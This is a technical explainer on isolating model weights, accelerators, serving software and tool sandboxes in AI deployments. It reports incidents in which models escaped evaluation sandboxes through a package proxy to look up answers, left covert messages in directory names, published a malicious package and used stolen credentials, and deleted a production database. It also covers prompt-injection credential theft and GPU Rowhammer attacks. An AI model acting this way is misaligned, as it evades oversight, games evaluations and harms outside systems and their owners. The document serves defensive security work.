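# Isolating Model Weights, Accelerators and Tools in AI Deployments

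## The parts of an AI deployment and what separating them protects

An AI deployment is the set of machines and programs through which people use a trained AI model. Its central part is the model weights, the trained numbers that define the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Accelerators are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and they do the computing. A serving framework queues and groups requests from many users and sends the accelerators instructions for computing the responses. To act as well as answer, the model also needs tools, such as a command line or a company database, and an agent harness. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, passes its tool calls on and returns the results.

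Isolation means arranging these parts so that an intruder or fault in one cannot spread freely to the others. Most isolation methods come from cloud computing, where engineers developed them to separate tenants, which are customers or workloads that share hardware but have no reason to trust one another. These methods only partly fit an AI deployment, because its parts have to work together on every request.

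### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails, repair the code and report the result in the company's issue tracker. The harness receives this message first and adds information to it. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex adds standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of file permissions and network access, and the current working directory. It sends the message and these additions over the network as one request.

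The request arrives at a gateway. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the gateway's jobs as routing requests, limiting their rate, counting tokens and filtering content. It also notes that security and audit rules often call for a log of requests and responses. So the gateway handles conversations in readable form and can admit a request, refuse it or send it to a particular server. The documentation of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, describes a gateway of this kind as a proxy that picks the best server for each request by cost or performance.

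The next part is the serving framework, which runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). The *Architecture Overview* of vLLM, a popular open-source framework, describes how vLLM splits the work among several processes. A process is a running program with its own region of memory, which the operating system prevents other processes from reading. One process, the API server, turns the text into tokens, the integers that stand for words and pieces of words. Another, the engine core, schedules requests and manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate values for text already processed so that the accelerator doesn't have to recompute them. Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads the weights and runs the model. A machine with four GPUs therefore needs six processes.

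Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Here is a GIFT* that once the user's text has become tokens, the CPU has little need to read it. The CPU puts data at the right address and starts the next computation, while the KV cache and other values derived from the text stay on the GPU. The serving software still has a lot of control over that data, because it keeps the table that links blocks of cache to requests. Shi and colleagues broke into an older version of vLLM through a known flaw and altered one function so that it always returned the blocks of the first request. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same moment, and Bob received a greeting addressed to Alice. The altered software caused this by giving the GPU the wrong address, without reading Alice's message.

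The weights and the KV cache share the accelerator's fast memory. The service loads the weights from the data centre's storage when it starts. In an example from vLLM's documentation, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters fill roughly 810 GB, or about 50 GB on each of 16 GPUs. The cache grows with the conversation. Shi and colleagues give a figure of 400 KB per token for OPT-13B, an older open model, or about 800 MB for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. When GPU memory runs short, the framework may move part of the cache into the CPU's memory, so that both memories hold private data.

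Data moves between the two memories by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the CPU handling each transfer. DMA is fast, but a faulty or hijacked device could use it to read the memory of any program on the machine. The usual guard is an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that sits between devices and main memory and keeps a table of permitted addresses for each device. High-speed networks in AI data centres extend DMA from one machine to another, so the question of who may read which memory also arises between servers.

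The accelerator outputs a sequence of tokens, which the serving framework turns back into text and streams to the harness. The text is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, in this case to run the failing test. The model has produced only text, which has no effect until the harness acts on it. In a post on the blog of SIGPLAN, a professional group for programming-language research, Shraddha Barke and colleagues give the example of booking a flight. The user asks for a flight, the model answers that it needs the booking tool, and the control software checks that the tool is on a list of permitted ones before calling it.

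The test runs in a tool sandbox, the confined environment for code and commands that a model issues. A sandbox is commonly a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker can break out of either kind of sandbox and reach the host machine or the memory of another container or virtual machine.

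The exchange between the harness and the sandbox can be very simple. In the hosted agents that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes, the harness sends a name and an input, and the sandbox returns a string of text. The sandbox has authority over the files inside it and any network paths and credentials its builders left within reach. It need not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software, must enforce their own limits.

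Adding an entry to the issue tracker requires a credential. In Anthropic's design, the model's call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from a vault outside the sandbox and calls the outside service, so the harness never handles the credential. The proxy therefore holds the power to act in the company's name, and a mistake there has consequences that a mistake in the sandbox would not.

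The tracker's reply returns by the same route, and the harness adds it to the end of the prompt and sends the whole conversation through the gateway again. The server can reuse its earlier work because the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times in a turn, until the model answers with a message instead of a tool call. Someone other than the user may have written the text in any tool result, and the model reads it alongside the user's instructions.

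### What there is to protect, and from whom

The weights are the asset that a thief can steal whole. In a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues argued that someone with a copy has nearly unrestrained use of the model. The gateway's rate limits and filters do not apply to a copy running elsewhere. User data is the second asset, and it is held in several places, including the gateway's logs, the tokens in CPU memory, the KV cache and the files in the sandbox. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for facilities that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, covers weights, algorithms and the data involved in inference, the running of a trained model. Giving a model tools adds credentials and outside systems to the list of assets. Credentials matter because of the access they give, and the outside systems belong to other people,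 who may not know that the deployment exists.

The most familiar attacker is an outsider who exploits a software flaw. He can only send requests to the system, and he looks for a bug that lets him run his own code. A deployment's exposure to him depends on its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold. In an ordinary deployment, keeping one user's data private from another depends on the serving framework and the libraries beneath it. Shi and colleagues counted 146,000 lines of code in the serving framework vLLM, with 31 publicly registered vulnerabilities, and 2.4 million lines in PyTorch, the machine-learning library on which vLLM builds, with 18. vLLM also received about 7,500 changes in a year, so any audit of it is soon out of date.

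Another tenant has a better starting position because he may legitimately run programs on the same machine. He can try to break out of his container or virtual machine, or stay inside it and watch for side channels, which are unintended signals that leak a victim's information. For instance, if two workloads share a memory cache, one can time its own reads and infer from the delays what the other has been doing. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models with other software, describes attackers who place a malicious workload beside an AI service and read hardware measurements to recover its weights or the arrangement of its layers.

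The operator of the machines controls the operating system and the hypervisor and has physical access to the hardware. Shi and colleagues imagine an administrator at an outsourced service who wants users' conversations as training data. Such a person could inspect CPU memory, use direct memory access (DMA) to read the GPU's memory, or mount a cold-boot attack, which recovers data that lingers in memory chips after a restart. An AI company that rents its servers has the cloud provider as its operator, while the company's users have both the cloud provider and the company as theirs. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from the operator while the data is being processed. It relies on attestation, which Irregular, a security company, describes as a cryptographic way to verify the code that handles the data.

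Banerjee and colleagues sort attackers by their access, from remote users to people with physical access to the hardware, and list the parties one might have to trust, from chip makers to software developers. Neither list includes the model. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for a hypervisor built to hold dangerous models, treats the deployed model as the attacker, which may try to leave its confinement by accident or by malice. Unlike the other three attackers, the model starts inside the deployment. It can issue tool calls without a stolen password because it is deployed to issue them.

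A model can become an attacker because someone has misled it. Prompt injection means planting text in a web page, file or tool result so that the model treats it as an instruction. Anthropic found that its own earlier agent design was vulnerable to this. The harness, credentials and model-written code shared a single container, so someone using prompt injection only had to get Claude, Anthropic's model, to read its own environment to obtain the credentials. That person could then start new sessions without the original limits.

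A model can also do damage without being misled, by pursuing an assigned task in ways no one intended, and in 2026 this happened in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes evaluations of the company's models in sandboxes without internet access. The sandboxes could reach one shared service, which downloaded software packages from the internet and supplied them. The models got that service to send requests to the internet on their behalf. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them. OpenAI says that attempts to look up the answers to the evaluation tasks were a primary driver of what followed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models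 and datasets, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

A reference monitor is a component that checks every access, that nobody can bypass or alter, and that is small enough to verify. The block on internet access in OpenAI's sandboxes did not meet this standard, because the package service provided a way round it. In a covert channel, a sender and a receiver deliberately communicate through something not meant for communication, unlike in a side channel, where the victim leaks information unwillingly. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, made a covert channel by encoding messages in directory names on the package service, where other agents could read them. Mickens and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could be both sender and receiver, hiding information for itself in a processor's internal state.

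### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and containment

Confidentiality means that only those entitled to a piece of information can read it. In 2023, a bug in a caching system broke confidentiality at OpenAI by letting some ChatGPT users see other users' chat titles and histories. The company took the service offline for a time.

Integrity means that only authorised parties can change data or code. Banerjee and colleagues outline how a remote attacker might violate it. A crafted prompt triggers a bug in a software library that makes the machine read the same rows of memory repeatedly, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows. If those rows contain weights, the model begins to give wrong answers, even though nobody has opened a file or logged in.

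Availability means that the service works when legitimate users need it. An attacker can undermine it by sending requests that look ordinary but require a lot of computation, a threat that Guo and Tomlinson list.

These three properties are the traditional ones in computer security, but a deployment with tools also needs containment, which means that the effects of the model's actions stay within the systems its operators meant it to touch. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents describes a clear failure of containment. An outside partner had built a security exercise and told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from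 one of them to get into a real security vendor's database. Anthropic blames the model's behaviour as well as the environment, but believes that working isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

The properties can conflict. A gateway that records every prompt and response helps its operators notice when a model starts to misbehave, but its log also holds private conversations that someone may steal.

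The request in the example crossed four boundaries that bear on these properties.

| Boundary | What normally crosses it | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and accelerator | The weights, on their way from storage into accelerator memory | A thief obtains the model and can run it without limits; someone who alters the weights changes the answers that every user gets |
| Accelerator and serving software | Tokens, memory addresses and commands to start computations | One user's data appears in another user's answer, or an intruder in the serving software reads the accelerator's memory |
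| Model and tools | Tool calls in one direction, results in the other | Injected text or a reckless plan turns into action with the credentials of the user or the company |
| Tools and network | Package downloads and calls to outside services | Code in the sandbox attacks other people's systems or carries private data and credentials out |

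## How AI workloads differ from independent tenants

A cloud provider makes money by running many customers' workloads on one machine, so it needs to isolate customers strongly from one another. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a program called Firecracker to run microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start fast and have few emulated devices for an intruder to attack. Firecracker's design rule is to treat customer workloads as both "sacred" and "malicious", meaning that AWS must leave them alone and also defend everything else against them.

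*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how AWS uses Firecracker in Lambda, a service that runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers. Customers may run any Linux program, but one workload must not be able to read another's data, or even infer it. AWS also wants the workloads on a machine to be unrelated, because it sells more capacity than the machine has and bets that the customers won't all be busy at once.

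Cloud isolation assumes that tenants don't need to communicate with each other, that each wants to keep its own secrets, and that each runs arbitrary code. In an AI deployment, the first assumption fails almost completely. The second fails in ways that matter more for security, and the third holds for the tools but not for the accelerators.

### Tenants have no need to talk

A Lambda microVM receives an event and returns a response over an ordinary network connection, and very little else crosses its boundary. Agache and colleagues accept some loss of efficiency to keep the microVM loosely coupled to the system outside it.

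The parts of an AI deployment exchange too much data to be isolated the way independent tenants are. The KV cache for a single conversation can run to hundreds of megabytes. Some serving frameworks process the prompt on one GPU and generate the answer on another, so the whole cache has to move between them while the user waits. A boundary that noticeably slowed this traffic would make the service worse for everyone, and operators would be tempted to switch it off.

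Hardware makers have responded by joining the parts more closely. Nvidia's GH200 combines a CPU and a GPU in one module with a shared address space, and automatically moves data the GPU uses often into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that the counters behind this feature serve the whole GPU, even when the operator has divided it into supposedly isolated partitions. The partitions can therefore signal to each other through the same feature that speeds up the exchange. A designer can place the boundary where little data crosses it, such as between the harness and the sandbox. Where traffic is heavy, the designer can check who owns each piece of data without inspecting its contents, as Shi and colleagues' system GIFT does.

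The users of a model also share much more than the customers of a cloud do. Lambda can give every function its own microVM because each microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead. But the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example occupies 16 GPUs, so giving ten users their own copies would take 160. In practice, one process serves all the users by combining their requests into a single table of numbers, which the GPUs process using one copy of the weights.

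Sharing the weights is fairly harmless in itself, since answering a question reads them without changing them. But a virtual machine around the process only keeps outsiders out, and doesn't separate the users who share the process. Those users must be separated inside the program, between rows of a table and blocks of a cache, where a cloud provider's usual tools don't apply.

### Each tenant guards its own secrets

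A cloud customer owns its secrets and has good reason to protect them. An AI deployment combines secrets with different owners in one computation. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish the owner of the model, the owner of the user's data and the owner of the machines. The model and the user's data must be brought together in memory to produce an answer, and that memory may belong to the owner of the machines. The model then processes all this material, and whether it reveals a secret depends on its training and its recent input.

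What a model reads can affect the commands it sends to tools. Language models inherently don't distinguish instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC. The agency suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Operating systems address a similar problem by giving each program its own memory, so that one program's data can't interfere with another's. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports no deliberate equivalent in the agents it examined. The results of successive tool calls all go into the same context, the text that the model reads, so a hostile web page and a customer's records can both be in it.

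Checking permissions doesn't stop an agent from acting for the wrong tenant, because the agent often has permission to act for that tenant too. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes experiments with agents that were entitled to work for more than one tenant. When an agent chose the wrong tenant, conventional validation accepted every call. Several agents wrote that the request raised an authorisation problem and then supplied the data anyway. An interface tied to one tenant refused such calls regardless of the model's output. Designers should therefore fix a tool's scope before the model gets involved, using information the model can't change.

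Cloud tenants also rarely conspire with each other. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) explains that a covert channel can carry more information than a side channel because the sender cooperates, whereas a side-channel attacker has to synchronise with the victim and filter out noise. Copies of one model could cooperate as sender and receiver. They might not need to agree on a code beforehand, because their shared weights could carry a convention. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) acknowledges that its test could miss such a convention. It is unclear how readily models would cooperate in this way without instruction, although OpenAI's agents did leave each other messages in directory names.

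Which hardware an operator can safely share depends on whether one workload is willing to send information to another. Ge and colleagues knew of no side-channel attack through the memory bus, the link between processor cores and main memory, and thought one was probably infeasible. But the bus is fast as a covert channel, and they doubted that the hardware of the time could close it. A cloud provider can reasonably accept this risk. An operator who needs to keep two copies of a model from communicating should avoid running their sandboxes on the same machine at the same time.

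The more agents an operator runs, the more likely it is that one will find a gap in the sandbox. Suppose an agent has one chance in a thousand of finding an obscure gap during a task. If a thousand agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Copies of one model will tend to try the same things, so the true figure may well be lower. But if the agents can share what they find, they can all use the gap once one of them has found it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out that some agents can create sub-agents, so the operator may not have chosen how many are running.

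In discussing capacity planning, Agache and colleagues observe that several workloads from one application behave like a single workload. It seems sensible to treat security the same way when a thousand sandboxes run the same agent. A limit of five suspicious requests per sandbox allows 5,000 across the fleet, so the operator should count them together. Agents could also pass messages through any store that one can write to and another can read. Mickens and colleagues go further and propose hypervisors that refuse connections from one another.

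### Each tenant runs arbitrary code

On the accelerator, an AI workload is easier to isolate than an ordinary cloud workload because it varies less. Firecracker shows how much simpler isolation software can be when it supports less variety. QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulates over 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, partly because it doesn't support Windows or USB. Agache and colleagues say that making assumptions about the guests made it significantly easier to develop. But Firecracker still has to accept any Linux program that a customer supplies.

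An accelerator that serves a language model repeatedly runs the same few programs. Shi and colleagues needed rules for only 29 families of GPU programs to cover the models that two serving frameworks support. These programs contain few branches, so an engineer can work out in advance how each one moves data and reject any program that isn't on an approved list. A cloud provider that restricted its tenants this way would lose customers. However, the source code of some GPU programs is unavailable, and people still have to do part of the analysis by hand.

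This advantage does not extend to the tool sandbox, because a coding agent keeps writing new programs, which are as arbitrary as anything a Lambda customer might upload. Cloud isolation methods therefore apply there almost unchanged.

An AI operator can also pause an agent's sandbox, look through its memory or delete it halfway through a task. AWS does not have that freedom with a customer's workload, which it is expected to leave alone. The main restraint on the AI operator is the privacy of the user whose files are in the sandbox.

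### Does a slow covert channel matter?

A physical server might host two virtual machines, one rented by a hospital and the other by a games company. Malicious software on the hospital's machine could send patient records to its author by signalling through shared hardware, if the author had managed to rent the other machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second this way between two partitions of one GPU.

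The malicious software has little reason to use a covert channel, because the hospital's machine already has a network connection. An ordinary link of one gigabit per second is more than 100,000 times faster. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, call such a covert channel "not a particular concern" for this reason. Ge and colleagues likewise consider covert channels impossible to prevent in a public cloud and concentrate on side channels, through which the hospital could lose secrets without any malicious software on its machine. Agache and colleagues, however, include covert channels among the risks that Lambda's isolation should address.

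In an AI deployment, the virtual machines could instead be two tool sandboxes, each controlled by a separate copy of the same model. One contains the hospital's records and has no network access, while the other uses an internet connection to do research on the web. The hidden channel is then the only way out of the first sandbox, and it leads to the second. At 8,500 bits per second, the transfer times are as follows.

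| What the first sandbox sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.03 seconds |
| A record of 8,000 characters | 64,000 bits | 7.5 seconds |
| The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters | 810 GB | 24 years |

So the channel is a serious problem for keys and patient records but a negligible one for the weights, which a tool sandbox shouldn't be able to reach anyway. Slowing the channel gives limited protection, because even at one bit per second the key would leak in a little over four minutes.

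The danger from the channel depends on the network rules. If both sandboxes had open internet access, they would be much like the two virtual machines, and the channel would add little to the risk of a leak. If neither had access, the records would stay inside, but the two copies could still use the channel to coordinate. That would matter if one was supposed to check the other's work, or if an evaluation depended on their working separately. An operator can therefore avoid the worst case fairly easily by never placing a sandbox that holds secrets on the same machine as one that can reach the internet.

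### The case for treating an agent as a hostile tenant

Many security engineers would say that these differences are overstated. Zenla and Huang, in *The Untrusted Tenant*, argue that an agent is simply a tenant that nobody should trust, and that the multi-tenant cloud "already solved the hard version of this problem". They would give each agent its own kernel, block network access by default, issue credentials that expire with the session and start every session in a clean environment. One advantage of their argument is that it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. They mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze, with no attacker involved. They say an operator can enforce limits on what a model can reach even though nobody can guarantee that it will behave.

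Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who also worked on Firecracker, makes a similar case in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He wants a strict, predictable layer of control outside the agent, with a single gateway for every tool call. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, capped at the purchase price, the company knows the most it can lose on an order, whatever prompt injection attack the agent encounters. He adds that cloud services are generally already designed to handle malicious clients, so much of the work is done.

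The Australian guidance, which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain helped write, also tells organisations to handle AI within established security frameworks. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, applies the argument to the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. He writes that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

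Much of this is right. Treating the agent as hostile is a better starting point than trusting it, and an open connection that should have been closed led to the four incidents Anthropic assessed. None of the differences above justifies omitting a control Zenla and Huang recommend.

But proper configuration can only enforce the protections that a control's designers intended. Zenla and Huang themselves describe the problem the cloud solved as keeping "mutually distrustful workloads" apart, and copies of one model may not distrust each other. A perfectly configured cloud server may still have covert channels that its designers knowingly left open. Standard cloud practice also has no setting that separates two users whose requests are in the same table on the same GPU.

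An agent also needs real authority to be useful, whereas a hostile tenant has no legitimate need for its neighbour's data. Brooker's gateway could enforce its refund rule without error and a misled agent could still refund every order in the shop. Narrower permissions reduce this problem, and the results in *The Stochastic Deputy* are good evidence for them. Even there, twelve attempts succeeded, although the interface never accepted a call naming another tenant. The agents forged the scope outside the interface, through a gap in the test harness. The real deployment closes that gap with cryptography, a known technique, though using it depended on someone noticing the gap.

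The word "misconfigured" also doesn't fully fit the OpenAI case. By TechRadar's own account, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, their only approved route out. Brooker recommends a similar setup, with a single controlled route. The proxy may have been a weak safeguard, as the article argues, but checking its settings would not have revealed the flaw.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners seem to accept that the familiar controls are not enough for now. They say agentic systems are harder to secure than traditional ones and advise organisations to use agentic systems only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

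## Dividing an accelerator between workloads

Accelerators are expensive, and a small model can leave most of one idle. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Topology-Aware Virtualization over Inter-Core Connected Neural Processing Units* (2025) that most traditional machine-learning models use less than half of the arithmetic capacity of Google's TPU. Operators therefore try to run several workloads on one device. The methods for doing this differ in how much of the device the workloads share and in which software must work correctly to keep them isolated.

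### Giving a virtual machine the whole device

In passthrough, the hypervisor gives a whole device to one virtual machine, which loads the ordinary driver and sends commands to the GPU directly. The hypervisor relies on the IOMMU to keep the GPU's DMA transfers away from other people's data. The driver gives the GPU addresses as they appear inside the virtual machine, and the IOMMU translates them into physical memory addresses using a table that lists only that virtual machine's memory.

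GPUs and network cards in a server often connect through switches, which can pass data directly between devices without going through the IOMMU. A setting called Access Control Services makes the switches send this traffic to the IOMMU first, but this adds delay. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM turned the setting on in Vela, a cloud system for training AI models. IBM also let the network cards store translated addresses, so that a card could still exchange data directly with a GPU. The hypervisor then depends on the card to use only addresses that the IOMMU has given it.

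Passthrough isolates customers well because no other customer's work runs on the device at the same time. A flaw in the GPU driver also does less harm, since the driver runs inside each customer's own virtual machine. But even a small job occupies an entire GPU.

### Making one device appear as several

Single-root I/O virtualisation (SR-IOV) makes one physical device appear as several on the server's internal bus. The host configures the device through its physical function, and the hypervisor can pass each of the device's virtual functions through to a different virtual machine. Each virtual function has its own identity on the bus, so the IOMMU can apply a separate table to each.

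SR-IOV covers only the connection between the device and the rest of the server. The manufacturer decides how the device divides its own processors, caches and memory, so two accelerators that both support SR-IOV can isolate their users very differently. Isolation also differs between versions of Nvidia's virtual GPUs. According to Nvidia, a manager program on the hypervisor gives each virtual machine a fixed amount of GPU memory. In one version, the virtual machines take turns on the same processors, while in another, each has its own processors and cache.

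### Taking turns, or running side by side

A program on an Nvidia GPU runs in a context, which resembles a process on a CPU and has its own address space. Nvidia's *Architecture* explains that the GPU normally runs work from different contexts in turn. Time slicing relies on this to share a GPU between workloads. An administrator lists one GPU in Kubernetes as several replicas, which Kubernetes gives to different workloads.

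Nvidia's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that time-sliced replicas of a GPU have no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning about memory and computation. Separate address spaces should still stop an ordinary program from reading its neighbour's data. But one program can take memory that another needs, and both programs' data stays in the same memory chips while they take turns. Time slicing works on every Nvidia GPU that AWS offers, so it is a reasonable choice for one team's own jobs.

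Taking turns wastes capacity when each program is too small to fill the GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run on the GPU at once. A control program starts an MPS server under the user's Linux account, and each process connects to that server as a client. The client sends its work directly to the GPU. Clients have separate address spaces but share the caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. An operator can cap the share of the GPU that a client uses, but the cap doesn't reserve capacity for the others.

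A fault in one MPS client can also crash others. Suppose client A runs on GPU 0, client B on GPUs 0 and 1, and client C on GPU 1. According to Nvidia's *When to Use MPS*, a fatal fault in A's work forces all three to exit, even though A and C share no GPU. An MPS server normally accepts clients from only one Linux user. The operator can lift this restriction, but Nvidia says this removes the isolation between users. MPS is therefore best for processes that belong to the same service and would fail together anyway.

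### Partitioning the hardware

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a single GPU's memory and compute hardware into instances. Nvidia's *Concepts* uses the example of an A100 with 40 GB of memory, which has eight memory slices of 5 GB each and seven compute slices. An administrator combines these slices into instances of certain permitted sizes. The smallest has one compute slice and one memory slice, while a larger one has three compute slices and four memory slices (20 GB).

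Each instance has its own cache banks, memory controllers, path between processors and memory, and copy engines, which move data by DMA. One customer can therefore saturate its memory without slowing another, and an error in one instance doesn't stop the others. An administrator can subdivide an instance's processors, but the subdivisions share memory and copy engines, so they are a poor boundary between customers.

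The instances still share the GPU's firmware, power supply and connection to the CPU, as well as any circuit that the manufacturer didn't divide, such as the counters behind the PAGE404 leak. If they serve containers on one machine, they also share the host's driver.

MIG is also rigid. An A100 supports at most seven instances, and an administrator can change the layout only while the GPU is idle. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) required two equal partitions on an A100, and the best available layout left one of the seven compute slices unused. The paper concluded that MIG isolates performance well, based on running a model at its maximum steady rate in one partition while increasing the load in the other. Nvidia's newer Green Contexts reserve processors in software and added no measurable overhead in the paper's tests,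 but they don't isolate memory.

### Virtual NPUs

Neural processing units (NPUs) are accelerators designed for neural networks. In some, such as Graphcore's IPU, each core has its own memory and sends results directly to other cores. A program specifies which core does each piece of work, so two customers' programs might both specify core 3.

Feng and colleagues designed a system called vNPU to solve this problem. It gives each customer a set of virtual cores and keeps a table that matches them to physical ones. When an instruction arrives for a customer's virtual core 3, a router in the NPU looks up the physical core and sends the instruction there. Data travelling between cores goes through a similar translation. NPUs load weights in large blocks, so vNPU also records memory permissions for large ranges of addresses. With the small pages that CPUs use, one missing table entry could delay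 a whole transfer.

The hypervisor can choose any suitable group of cores, which makes the division more flexible than MIG's. In tests with several workloads, a Transformer model ran up to 1.92 times as fast as under a MIG-like scheme. Feng and colleagues used programmable hardware and a simulator, so the design's performance in a commercial chip is still unknown.

| Method | Separate for each workload | Still shared | What must work correctly |
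|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | The whole device and its driver | The server's bus and power supply | Hypervisor, IOMMU, device firmware |
| SR-IOV | Identity on the bus, permitted main memory | Whatever the manufacturer did not divide, often processors and caches | Hypervisor, IOMMU, host driver, device firmware |
| Time slicing | Address space | Processors (in turn), caches, memory controllers, copy engines, driver | Driver and scheduler |
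| MPS | Address space | Processors (at the same time), caches, memory controllers, copy engines, driver, fatal faults | Driver, MPS server, every other client |
| MIG | Processors, caches, memory controllers, copy engines | Firmware, power supply, link to the CPU, often the driver | Partitioning hardware, firmware, driver, any hypervisor |
| Virtual NPU (vNPU) | Cores and their local memory, routes between cores, memory ranges | NPU controller, memory outside the cores | Hypervisor, routing hardware |

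### Flaws in drivers and container toolkits

The GPU driver is a weak point in several of these methods. It runs in the operating system's kernel, and all the containers on a machine send commands to the same driver. Alex Zenla, whose company Edera sells an alternative based on a hypervisor, told LinuxInsider that many GPU drivers are large, closed-source programs with the highest privileges on the CPU. A bug in one can expose all the kernel's memory on the host. MIG does little to reduce this risk if two containers with separate instances use the same driver. Running each workload in its own virtual machine is safer because each has its own copy of the driver.

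Containers add another privileged program, the container toolkit. A container doesn't include a GPU driver, so the toolkit makes the host's driver files available inside the container when it starts. The toolkit does this with the host's privileges while processing settings from the container image, so an attacker who supplies the image may be able to trick it into misusing those privileges (a "confused deputy" attack). The security company Wiz found serious flaws in Nvidia's toolkit in 2024 and again in 2025, each of which could let a malicious container take over the host. Partitioning the GPU can't stop these attacks because they don't touch its processors or memory.

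### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which can leak if a program keeps activating a nearby row. The remote attack on weights described earlier exploits this effect, called Rowhammer. Engineers have known about it in ordinary main memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on an Nvidia GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory.

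The attacker shares a time-sliced GPU with the victim. He tests his own memory until he finds a bit that flips, then releases that memory so that the victim's model is loaded into it. During his turns, which last 250 milliseconds by default, he reads nearby rows repeatedly. The memory's defence refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank, a subdivision of the chip, so attacks that used 17 or more rows got past it.

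A single flipped bit could ruin a model. The weights were 16-bit numbers, and flipping the top exponent bit multiplied a weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. The image classifier ResNet50 fell from 80% accuracy to below 0.1%, and four other classifiers did equally badly. Flips in less significant bits made almost no difference. The attacker couldn't choose which weight to hit, but eight attempts were usually enough.

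*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack on page tables, which record the physical memory that each program may use. An attacker who changes an entry can access all the GPU's memory, including other programs' data.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped these attacks. The GPU stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one wrong bit and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC used about 6.5% of memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10%. Operators don't always accept this overhead. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC switched off by default.

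ECC turned out to be a weaker defence than it had seemed, because an attack can cause so many bit flips that two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. It activates the rows near the target much more often, whereas earlier attacks had activated those rows no more often than the decoy rows that occupied the memory's defence.

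When two bits flip, ECC detects the error but can't repair it. The GPU stops every program and needs a reset. With ECC on, this happened about once an hour. Recovery in a cloud takes roughly 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep a machine offline for about five and a half hours a day. The GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop, during which a corrupted page table still works. Lin and colleagues used this delay to gain root access (full control of the operating system) on a host with its IOMMU disabled.

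When three bits flip, ECC can treat the error as a single wrong bit, change a fourth bit, and let the program continue. The attackers used this to gain root access even with the IOMMU enabled. An IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the memory it shares with its driver, so a hijacked GPU can still exploit flaws in the driver. The attackers needed about four days to find suitable bits, but then gained control of the memory in less than two minutes.

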